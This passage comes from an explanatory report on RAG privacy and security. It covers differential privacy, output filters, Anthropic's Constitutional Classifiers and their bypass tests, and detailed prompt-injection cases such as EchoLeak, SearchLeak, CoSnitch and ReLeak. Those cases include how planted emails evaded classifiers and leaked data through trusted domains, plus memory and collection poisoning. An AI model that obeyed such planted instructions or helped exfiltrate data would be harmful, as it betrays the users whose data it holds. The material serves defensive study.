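An attacker who retrieves chunks at random needs about 1,390 questions to get half the collection, compared with 1,000 if no chunk came up twice. With a limit of 50 questions a day, asking 1,390 questions would take one account 28 days, but 28 accounts could do it in a day. As with distillation, a daily limit helps only if new accounts are hard to get.

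The company could also count how many different chunks each account has received. Forty questions can draw on up to 400 chunks. A technician repairing one machine might receive only 60, because the answers keep coming from the same manual, whereas a crawler is designed to get as close to 400 as possible. The retrieval log already contains this information, and the company can combine the counts for accounts that seem to belong to the same person.

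Limits on the number of questions protect much less against membership inference, which takes 30 questions or fewer. A hospital can't set a limit that low without stopping its doctors from working.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one document can affect what a system reveals. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections that differ by one document. A randomised system $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

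$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0$, adding a patient's record can raise the probability of a particular answer from 10% to at most 16.5%. An observer therefore can't learn much about whether the record is there or about anything that appears only in it, but this protection doesn't cover a fact found in hundreds of records.

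A system can limit how much an answer reveals about any one document by dividing the retrieved documents into groups and running the model separately on each. Each run votes on the next word, and the system adds random noise to the vote count. One document can change only one vote, and the noise hides that change. The method works well for a doctor looking for a pattern across many patients, but poorly for a repair chatbot, because the correct torque may appear in only one manual and the noise will tend to hide it.

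The guarantee weakens with every answer. Under simple composition, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so 100 answers at 0.5 each give

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=100\times0.5=50.$$

The guarantee would allow a set of answers to be $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, times as likely with the record as without it. The true leakage may be small, but this bound is too weak to show that.

Better accounting can lower the total. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, compares several methods, including a known formula that allows a small extra $\delta$:

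$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=T\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}+\varepsilon\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

For 100 answers at $\varepsilon=0.5$ each and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the formula gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 38.5 instead of 50, which is still far too high. The savings almost disappear when each answer uses more of the budget. At $\varepsilon=2$ per answer, even the best possible general method gives 199.6 instead of 200.

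Useful answers currently need privacy budgets of at least that size. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that releases only a few keywords from the documents, which the model then uses to write an answer. According to Zhang, this method begins to beat a model with no documents at an $\varepsilon$ of about 2 per answer, while an older voting method mostly needs 10 or more.

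Wu and colleagues reduce the total privacy loss much more by giving each document its own budget. Each answer uses only the budgets of documents that pass a relevance threshold, and the system stops using a document when its budget runs out. If each answer uses $\varepsilon_q$ and a document may contribute to at most $M$ answers, the total privacy loss for any number of questions is at most $M\varepsilon_q$. In their main tests, $M$ was 1.

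With a total $\varepsilon$ of 10, this system answered 100 questions and usually did better than the same model without documents. Simple composition needed a total $\varepsilon$ above 1,000 for similar quality. On the medical conversations, the protection reduced the Interrogation Attack's AUC from about 0.6 to 0.5. However, a model without documents is a weak baseline, and the three models tested were small and old.

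Retiring documents would also ruin the repair chatbot. If one question in four needs a certain page and the page can be used only once, Zhang calculates that the chance it has been retired reaches 50% in fewer than three questions. For a page that one question in a hundred needs, that chance reaches 50% after about 70 questions. Wu and colleagues suggest reusing earlier answers as source documents, which causes no further privacy loss, but a new question about the same page may need a detail that the earlier answer left out.

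A company can avoid the running total by using the whole budget once to create synthetic documents that preserve the general patterns of the originals. The chatbot can then answer any number of questions from them without weakening the guarantee, provided it never reads the originals again. Wu and colleagues tested one such method, and in many settings it did worse than using no documents, even with $\varepsilon=200$. The synthetic documents preserved the general character of the originals better than their facts.

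Three details can make a reported guarantee misleading:

- The guarantee usually covers one document, and a patient may have many. For a patient with 20 records, an $\varepsilon$ of 10 per document gives a bound of only 200 for the person.
- It covers only what the calculation includes. If the chatbot also shows the original source passages, Zhang proves that the guarantee fails for any $\varepsilon$, because a passage can't appear unless its document is in the collection.
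- An $\varepsilon$ of 10 is itself weak. It would allow an attack with an AUC of 0.99995, so the measured 0.5 is evidence that one attack failed and doesn't follow from the guarantee.

For these reasons, differential privacy isn't yet a practical way to protect a busy chatbot that has to give exact answers.

### What 118 papers on defences measured

Papers on protecting RAG systems often use the same words for different things. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 privacy papers and found that few explained which kind of leakage they were trying to prevent. Liu and colleagues therefore sorted their 118 papers by what each mainly measured. They also recorded whether an adaptive attacker had recovered the protected information over several questions. The numbers in the last column are derived from their percentages.

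| Main measurement | Papers | Papers in which an adaptive attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Source text copied into answers | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| Names and other identifiers in answers | 6 | 2 (33%) |
| Text reconstructed from embeddings or other stored data | 7 | 0 |
| Mathematical privacy bounds and similar indirect measures | 6 | 0 |
| Blocking access to documents | 26 | 1 (4%) |
| Detecting that a system used a collection | 18 | 1 (6%) |
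| Resistance to tampering, and correct attribution | 47 | 0 |

Only the 21 papers in the first three rows mainly measured whether protected content leaked. The imbalance is greater among the 15 papers on copyright and ownership. Of these, 11 mainly measured whether an owner could detect the use of a collection, and none mainly measured whether the system copied protected text into its answers. Detection can help the suppliers sue, but it doesn't prevent their manuals from leaking.

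The difference between 38% and 4% comes from only four papers. If those four successes had fallen at random among the 34 papers on copying and access blocking, there would be about a 3% chance of at least three being among the eight on copying. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though this is the most striking of several comparisons.

Part of the difference is probably due to a real advantage of access blocking. A permission filter with correct labels keeps forbidden text out of the context, so the model can't reveal it however many questions the attacker asks. A defence against copying has to let the model use the text in answers while preventing the attacker from getting too much of it. For example, Liu and colleagues' own copying filter stopped long exact copies but didn't prevent attackers from recovering facts.

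Unequal testing probably explains some of the rest. In 51 of the 118 papers the attacker could ask only one question, and 25 had no attacker asking questions. Only 11 let the attacker adapt later questions to earlier answers. A study without an adaptive attacker can't record successes by one, so if fewer of the papers on access blocking included such an attacker, the 4% would be too low. Liu and colleagues don't break down adaptive attackers by type of defence, so the size of this effect is unknown.

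The papers on tampering show why a low percentage can mislead. About half of them tested adaptive attacks fairly well, a larger share than in the other groups, but none recorded any recovery of protected content. Their attackers mostly tried to make the system give a false answer or follow a planted instruction. A system could resist all of these attacks and still disclose its whole collection to anyone who asked.

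Of the 118 papers, 108 reported that the defence improved protection, but researchers mostly tested their own defences against their own attacks, and 72 papers gave too little information about statistical uncertainty. A fairer comparison would test both kinds of defence against the same adaptive attacker, with the same documents and number of questions, and would count recovered facts as well as copied text. Even if access blocking performed much better, it wouldn't protect the repair manuals, because every visitor is allowed to ask about them.

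## Filtering what goes into and comes out of the model

Every visitor may ask about the repair manuals, so any control that protects the manuals has to examine the questions and answers themselves. An input filter checks what goes into the model, and an output filter checks the draft answer. Filters also provide a second check on confidential files, since a wrong label can let a chunk of the restructuring plan past the permission check.

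### One answer through four checks

Suppose a sales employee asks the manufacturer's assistant for help replying to a customer whose pump leaks. The draft answer names the customer's engineer, Petra Lang, and gives her private phone number. It copies a 30-token sentence about seals from a supplier's manual. It ends by suggesting that Lang call the southern office, because nobody will be left in the northern one after March.

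Pattern matching usually comes first because it is fast and cheap. The filter searches for text with a fixed form, such as an email address:

```
[A-Za-z0-9._%+-]+@[A-Za-z0-9.-]+\.[A-Za-z]{2,}
```

This matches a run of permitted characters, an @ sign, a domain name and an ending of at least two letters. A similar pattern matches Lang's phone number. Patterns also match harmless text. For example, a pattern for 16-digit payment card numbers also matches 16-digit serial numbers. The last digit of a card number depends on the others, so checking it rules out nine in ten random matches.

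Name recognition uses a small trained model that labels each word as part of the name of a person, place or company, or as none of these. The model needs context because "Lang" can be a surname or the German word for "long". The filter also needs a rule for which names to remove, since the employee can't write to Petra Lang without her name. For example, it could allow names from customer files that the employee may open.

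To find the copied sentence, the filter puts the answer into a standard form, for instance by ignoring capitals and punctuation, and compares every run of eight tokens with the protected manuals. The 30-token sentence contains 23 such runs. The manuals' 20,000 chunks hold about 8 million tokens, excluding overlaps, so storing an 8-byte fingerprint of each eight-token run takes only about 64 megabytes.

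None of these checks catches the remark about the northern office. Bodea and colleagues distinguish private information, such as a person's medical history, from confidential information that people have agreed to keep secret, such as an internal project. Patterns and name recognition mostly find private information. A trained classifier, a model that estimates the likelihood that a text belongs to a forbidden category, can also detect confidential subjects if its training examples covered them. But the company would have to guard a classifier trained on the closure, like an adapter, as closely as the plan itself. The classifier would also need information about who is asking, since a director may read about the closure.

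### Tests on private and protected text

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, measured what gets through when a chain lacks some of these checks. They planted one invented personal detail in each of 100 English documents and asked for it in five languages, with three phrasings in each. Their output filter had patterns for email addresses, phone numbers and nine-digit identifiers but no name recognition. It stopped all 60 details of those three kinds in every language. The other 40 documents contained a name or an address, and English requests extracted it from 35 of them.

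They then added an input filter, a language model with English instructions that judged each request without seeing the documents. These are the shares of the 40 names and addresses that leaked:

| Language of the request | Output filter only | Input and output filters |
|---|---|---|
| English | 87.5% | 0% |
| German | 77.5% | 0% |
| Arabic | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| Chinese | 62.5% | 0% |
| Swahili | 42.5% | 17.5% |

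Swahili requests extracted the least without an input filter but the most with one. The filter blocked every English request but only 77% of the Swahili ones. Li and colleagues suspect that machine translation made the purpose of the requests less clear. The input filter received only the translated request, while the model writing the answer also received the document. Translating the requests back into English didn't help. In a separate test, another version of the input filter was given the relevant document along with 17 requests it had previously let through, and it blocked 15 of them.

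The remaining leaks came from only three documents in Arabic and seven in Swahili, so the difference between those two languages could be chance. One small model from 2024 did the translating, judging and answering, and a current one might do better. The experiment also included no innocent requests, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. A company should therefore test its own filter with ordinary questions in every language its staff use.

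In their October 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues tested the comparison with protected text, using a filter that removed any run of eight tokens that matched a protected document. An attacker could ask three questions, choosing each after seeing the previous answer, and tried to learn three hidden facts from each of 40 documents. Without the filter, the attacker got an exact copy of at least 20 tokens from 55% of the documents and recovered 60.0% of the facts from Qwen3-8B. The filter cut the copying to zero, but the attacker still recovered 48.3% of the facts (58 of 120). With so few documents, much of the fall from 60.0% could be chance.

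The attacker had only 3.3% of the facts after one question and 5.0% after two, so a test that stopped there would have made the filter look excellent.

The filter misses facts because they can be very short. A bolt's tightening torque may take only three or four tokens. Matching shorter runs would catch more facts but would also remove many ordinary phrases. Even with runs of eight, the filter changed 7–17% of answers to ordinary questions in tests on four other models, though it hardly affected their accuracy because it removed only the matching words. Such a filter can help the manufacturer keep its promise not to republish the manuals, but it can't keep their contents secret.

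### Why most alarms are false

Leaks are rare in normal use, so even an accurate filter mostly raises false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million answers leak data, and a filter catches 95% of the leaks and wrongly flags 1% of the other answers. It raises $0.95\times100=95$ true alarms and $0.01\times999{,}900=9{,}999$ false ones. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx0.94\%.$$

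At 20,000 questions a day, the manufacturer's assistant would write a million answers in 50 days. In that time the filter would miss five leaks. It would also raise about 200 alarms a day, of which two would be real. At five minutes each, the alarms would take about 17 hours a day to review, and people who find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100 will probably stop looking carefully.

Half the alarms would be right only if the filter wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless answer in 10,500. Few filters are that precise, but a second filter can check the answers that the first one flags. If it also catches 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. Nearly half the alarms are then right, but the two filters together miss ten leaks instead of five. This calculation assumes that the filters make unrelated mistakes. If both flag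 serial numbers as card numbers, for example, the second will remove few of those false alarms.

### Blocking, redacting or switching models

The application also needs a rule for what to do after an alarm. Blocking the whole answer is simplest, but then the sales employee gets no help with the pump, and most people whose answers are blocked will have done nothing wrong.

Redaction removes only the flagged part of an answer. The assistant can replace Lang's phone number with "[phone number]" and keep the rest. Redaction works less well for the closure, because "nobody will be left in the [removed] office after March" still reveals most of it. Replacing names in the stored documents can make searches worse. Bodea and colleagues point out that the software can instead remove personal details after the search, before the model reads the chunks. The model then can't reveal those details in any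 language.

Anthropic chose a different response for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it would tell users each time.

Switching to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's skill. It wouldn't protect private data, because the weaker model would read the same documents and could reveal the same phone number. The manufacturer could instead have the assistant write the answer again without the chunk that caused the alarm.

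A company that builds on Fable 5 has to plan for these switches. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a switch even if the question is harmless. API customers have to set up the switching themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the usual success code and a reason for stopping, and a program that checks only the code might show an employee an empty answer.

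The rate also varies widely between fields, although the average is under 5%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. If the testers counted every blocked question as wrong, the safeguards blocked about two questions in five. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology at launch so that it could release the model sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the biology classifier in August reduced switches to a weaker model in that field by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to the weaker model.

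Users can report a false alarm only if they know about it. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had also placed covert limits on some of Fable 5's capabilities, and withdrew them after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Fable 5's filters build on a method from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper's tests cover dangerous content, mainly information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and don't measure leaks of private data.

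The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers on each subject. Other software translates and rephrases them and adds known ways of disguising a request. The developers mix in harmless conversations, then train one classifier to judge requests and another to judge answers. When the rules change, they can edit the list and generate new training data, as Anthropic did for biology in August.

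Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and the best-known results don't all come from the same one. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, and none found a method that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable.

An improved version, which was practical to use, was tested only against automated attacks, so the thousands of hours of human testing are only indirect evidence for it. It blocked over 95% of the automated attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The share of ordinary conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7%.

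*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in this design. Some answers look harmless until one reads the question, so Anthropic's researchers had a single classifier read both. This took more compute, which they reduced by having a lightweight first stage check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to the larger classifier.

The final version's first stage is a linear probe, which reuses numbers the model has already calculated while writing. If $a_t$ is the list of these numbers at token $t$, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

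$$p_t=\sigma(w\cdot a_t+b),$$

where training sets $w$ and $b$, and the function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

The researchers paid outside testers to look for ways around each system. They counted a flaw as serious if one method got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

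| System | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Serious flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for question and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The three newer systems together had eight serious flaws in about a million attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have had about 19, so reading the question and answer together probably helps. The final version had one flaw in 198,000 attempts, which is too little evidence to show that it is safer than the two before it. Expert testers outside the paid programme also found methods that worked across the forbidden questions on the system with the low-compute classifier, although this took substantial effort and automated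 tools.

The refusal rates are low enough for everyday use, but most refusals could still be mistakes if dangerous requests are rare. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. If only 100 of the million were dangerous, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes.

### Filtering an answer as it appears

Chat applications usually stream an answer, showing each word as soon as the model produces it, so the filter has to judge unfinished sentences. After "The northern office will close", the next words might be "at noon on Friday" or "for good in March". If the filter waits for the rest, the employee has already read the start of the sentence, and removing the text won't undo that.

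A short delay solves this for text of fixed length. The application can catch copied runs of eight tokens by holding back only the latest seven, because the eighth completes the match. At 50 tokens a second, that is a delay of 0.14 seconds. Phone numbers and email addresses need a slightly longer delay. No fixed delay is enough for filtering by meaning, since a later sentence can change what an earlier one reveals.

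After every token, Sharma and colleagues' output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer when the estimate passes a threshold. Training such a classifier is awkward because each label applies to a whole answer. Two training examples may begin with the same harmless words, but only one may become harmful. Ordinary training would push the estimate for that shared opening towards 50%.

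Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by giving each position in an answer its own weight in training:

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average raw score over the latest 16 tokens, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With $\tau=1$, a passage that scores 3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of an opening that scores −4, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. Averaging over 16 tokens keeps one odd word from stopping an answer.

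The surrounding software must also stop sending an answer as soon as the classifier flags it. When people attacked Sharma and colleagues' prototype, a programming error let them receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. That is roughly 100 words, enough to reveal a phone number or the date of the closure. The manufacturer can avoid this problem by not streaming answers that draw on sensitive documents. An answer of 400 tokens would then appear after about eight seconds.

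### What no filter can guarantee

*LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that filtering by meaning can be undecidable, which means no program can give the right verdict in every case. For example, an answer might contain code that prints the restructuring plan once a long calculation finishes. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, so no filter can judge every such answer correctly.

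This argument applies only to a filter that must block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A company can avoid the problem with stricter rules, such as forbidding code altogether or having the repair chatbot reply only with a part number and a torque. Stricter rules don't remove the second difficulty that *LLM Censorship* raises, which is that a user can combine several permitted answers into a forbidden one, much as the sales employee could work out the closure from three harmless documents.

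Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a related result through cryptography. They prove that there are models for which no input filter much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful requests from harmless ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In a classic version, the solution is

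$$x^{2^t}\bmod n,\qquad n=pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are secret prime numbers. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can shorten the exponent by replacing $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. Everyone else has to square $x$ over and over, $t$ times. With $p=7$, $q=11$, $x=2$ and $t=10$, the shortcut reduces the exponent from 1,024 to 4 and gives $2^4=16$ at once, where a solver without the primes needs ten squarings. Real puzzles use enormous primes and far more squarings. If such a puzzle hides an instruction, a model with enough time can find it and a faster filter can't.

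The proof assumes that these puzzles are hard, that the filter has much less computing time than the model, and that the model solves the puzzle and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues admit that such a model is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived before someone exploited them. They cite the theft of over $60 million from the Ethereum network in 2016.

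They also prove a result about output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, but it assumes that harm is hard to recognise. That could be true of a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers, but not of a phone number. All their results concern filters outside the model. Cunningham and colleagues' probe reads the model's internal calculations, so the proofs don't directly cover it, though this doesn't make it secure.

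Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every bypass. It aims to make bypasses take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Bypassing filters can also make a model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two ways around the older filters, Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Anthropic also charges for some of the requests it blocks, to discourage coordinated attacks. Making a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker may need help with each one. If the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, the chance of getting all ten answers for a ten-step process is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%.

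Filters hinder someone who wants private data much less. A single answer can reveal the closure, and a bypass that makes the model worse at science may still leave it able to repeat a date.

The manufacturer can make extracting data harder by counting alarms for each account. Suppose it investigates anyone who triggers three alarms within ten questions, and the filter catches 95% of attempts to extract data and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary answers. Someone who keeps trying has a chance of $1-0.95^3$, or about 14%, of getting something out before the third alarm. An adaptive attacker would probably do better, because catch rates measured on fixed attacks tend to fall once attackers adjust to the filter. An innocent employee has about a 0.01% chance of triggering three alarms in ten questions. At 20,000 questions a day, the manufacturer would wrongly investigate someone about once every four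 days, instead of reviewing 200 false alarms daily. This assumes that false alarms are independent. An HR clerk who works with phone numbers all day would trigger them repeatedly, so the limit has to depend on the job.

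## Hidden instructions in retrieved documents

Counting alarms per account does not stop an attacker who has no account. A stranger can email an employee instructions meant for the model (indirect prompt injection), and a later search may put that email into the model's context alongside confidential documents.

This can happen even when every permission check works correctly. The assistant searches with the employee's permissions, so it finds only what the employee may read, but that includes email from strangers. It becomes a confused deputy, because it uses those permissions to look for what the stranger chooses. With a properly filtered search, an email to the sales employee couldn't expose the restructuring plan, but the same email to a director could.

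The attacker can't see the model's answer, so they often use a web address to get the data out. Whoever runs a website can see the full address of every page or image requested from it, and an address has room for a few hundred characters of other text. For example, the planted instructions might get the model to write an image address that combines the attacker's domain with a customer's discount. As soon as any program tries to load the image, the attacker's server records the discount, even if the image doesn't exist.

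Willison (2025) uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from attackers and a way to send data out. Removing any one prevents this kind of data theft, but an office assistant is useful largely because it has all three.

### How EchoLeak got past four controls

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ravia's team at Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, showed that one email from outside could make Copilot send out anything in its context, including retrieved files and earlier chat messages. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

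The email first had to turn up in a search. A short message has a single embedding, which is close to only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long email whose sections seemed to cover different workplace subjects and repeated the instructions in each. If each of ten sections reached the top results for a different 0.5% of an employee's questions, the email would turn up for 5% of them. An employee who asked 20 questions a day would then have a 64% chance of retrieving it on the first day.

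Four controls should have stopped what happened next:

1. Microsoft's injection classifier, a model trained to recognise planted instructions, checked the text before Copilot's language model read it. The researchers worded the instructions as requests to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let them through.
2. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers. It formats answers in Markdown, a simple notation that has several ways to write a link, and the filter recognised only the usual one.
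3. Copilot also removed outside images, which are more dangerous than links because a browser loads them without a click. The filter had the same gap for images.
4. The Copilot web page gave the browser a list of trusted domains, and the browser refused to load images from anywhere else. The researchers found a Microsoft Teams service on a trusted domain that would fetch any address it received. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the list allowed, and Teams passed the data on to the outside server.

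Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have drawn attention to the email, but the planted instructions also stopped it from citing the email. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

The classifier's task was the hardest of the four, because many legitimate emails also ask the recipient to look something up and pass it on. The gaps in the link and image filters were ordinary programming mistakes that Microsoft could correct. The list of trusted domains had a more fundamental flaw, because it controlled where the browser sent a request but not where the data ended up.

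Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft began repairs in April and completed them on its own servers in May. Aim Labs and Microsoft made the flaw public on June 11, 2025. Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers and that customers didn't need to do anything.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on a major AI application, as does SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Willison considers it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The two views are compatible, because earlier attacks also hid private data in a web address but, according to Ravia, either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could take only very limited data.

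### SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak

Researchers published more flaws in Microsoft's assistants in 2026, including SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak. The security company Varonis found the first two (Varonis, *SearchLeak*, 2026; Varonis, *CoSnitch*, 2026). The EchoLeak team, now part of Cato Networks, published ReLeak, a set of three separate attacks, on December 3 (Simonovich, *ReLeak*, 2026).

| Attack | Source of the instructions | What the user did | How the data got out | Repaired |
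|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Image loaded through Teams | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Link to Copilot's search page | Clicked the link | Image loaded through Bing | By June 15, 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Link to the consumer version of Copilot | Clicked the link | Copilot opened a web address | August 18, 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Image loaded through Bing | November 15, 2026 |
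| ReLeak, files | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Microsoft's servers processed a file Copilot had made | November 11, 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Copilot ran code that contacted an outside server | September 17, 2026 |

In SearchLeak and the data theft in CoSnitch, the instructions were in the link itself. Copilot read the search text in the address and acted on it as if the user had typed it. The links led to genuine Microsoft sites, so a filter that checks a site's reputation was unlikely to block them.

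SearchLeak also depended on timing. Copilot made the formatting in an answer harmless only after it had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the protection took effect. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of trusted domains, and Bing's image search fetched the outside address. Varonis recommends cleaning the text at the moment the browser displays it.

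CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, which users can connect to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. Copilot can open web pages to summarise them, and the researchers got it to open an address that contained text from the victim's email. Security software would detect only a routine page fetch by Copilot.

Varonis also found that a web page could write instructions into Copilot's permanent memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. Those instructions stayed active in later conversations, even after a password change, until the user deleted them. After an attack, a company whose assistant has a memory should therefore check that memory as well as reset the employee's account.

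In the ReLeak attacks, the victim didn't have to open the email. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that the researchers again got past Microsoft's protection with instructions that resembled legitimate requests. Antipov's *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (2026) notes that the image attack used much the same route through Bing as SearchLeak but needed no click. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak at least six weeks before Cato sent its first ReLeak report, so the fix evidently left a way through Bing open.

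The attack through files is harder to notice. Copilot could create a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with confidential data hidden in a link. Microsoft's servers later processed the file and requested the link, which sent the data out one to eight minutes after the conversation ended. Nobody had to open the file, and a filter that checked only the chat answer would have missed the leak.

For the attack through code, the researchers used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in an isolated environment called a sandbox. Microsoft had guaranteed in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, but the researchers got data out. Customers can add the same interpreter to agents they build, though according to Antipov nobody has confirmed that those agents had the flaw.

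### Known misuse and Microsoft's response

Neither Microsoft nor the researchers have reported a real theft through these flaws. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft had no evidence of malicious use of SearchLeak. Varonis had seen no malicious use of CoSnitch, and as of December 3 Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak.

This is better evidence against large-scale misuse than against a few targeted thefts. Microsoft can search its own records, because the stolen data would have passed through its servers in most of these attacks. Customers have much less evidence to examine, especially if the assistant never cites the email that caused the leak.

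Microsoft fixed all the flaws on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* confirms this for CoSnitch. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, although it scored only 6.5 on the standard ten-point severity scale, partly because the victim had to click.

Cato's researchers say in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, and that Copilot still couldn't reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions. Cato and Varonis both sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to stress the danger, but the dates support part of the criticism. CoSnitch stayed open for about eight months after Varonis reported it. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between July 29 and August 20, and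 Microsoft took about 12 to 16 weeks to fix those behind the image and file attacks. The repeated use of Bing suggests that Microsoft had been closing individual routes without checking every trusted service that could be used the same way.

### Planted passages and who may add documents

An outsider can also do damage without giving the model any instructions. If a competitor could add a passage with a wrong tightening torque to the manufacturer's repair collection, the chatbot might give that torque to customers. Researchers call this attack collection poisoning.

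PoisonedRAG, an attack that Wei Zou and others published in 2024, shows how to make a planted passage work. The passage $p$ has to get into the search results and then persuade the model. If $\phi$ is the embedding model, $q$ the expected question and $d_k$ the genuine chunk that ranks $k$th in a search returning $k$ chunks, the two conditions are

$$\cos(\phi(q),\phi(p))>\cos(\phi(q),\phi(d_k)),\qquad G(q,D_q)=r.$$

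Here $D_q$ is the set of retrieved chunks, which now includes $p$, and $r$ is the answer the attacker wants from the model $G$. The researchers built each passage from two parts. The first resembled the question closely enough for the search to find the passage, and could just repeat the question. A language model wrote the second, a short, plausible text supporting the false answer.

Planting five passages per question in a collection of about 2.7 million texts was enough to make Google's PaLM 2 give the false answer in 97% of cases. The collection's size offered little protection because the model saw only the top five results, all of which could be planted passages. With more results per question, genuine passages would have had a better chance of influencing the answer.

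Later attacks needed fewer passages. CorruptRAG used one for each question. UniC-RAG, from 2025, used 100 passages to attack 2,000 questions at once and succeeded more than 90% of the time. According to Xu and colleagues, it groups the questions and writes passages that work for a whole group. They also describe attacks on questions the attacker doesn't know in advance and attacks that make a system refuse to answer.

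Most of these results come from older models. A current model might be better at detecting that two passages contradict each other, but that doesn't help if the planted passage is the only one about a particular bolt.

Defences that act before retrieval have received little attention. Xu and colleagues counted four papers on them, out of 56 on defences, compared with 42 on planting content, out of 64 on attacks. The exact ratio depends on their choices, because they counted each paper once and selected 132 of the 552 that met their criteria, then added three. Later defences can also catch planted text, but Xu and colleagues warn that many of them look for passages that seem abnormal, and newer attacks use fluent text that fits the collection.

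RobustRAG, a later defence in their survey, processes each retrieved passage separately and combines the outputs. If three of ten passages are planted, the other seven can outvote them. This doesn't help the repair chatbot much, because the correct torque may appear in only one manual, and two planted passages would outnumber it.

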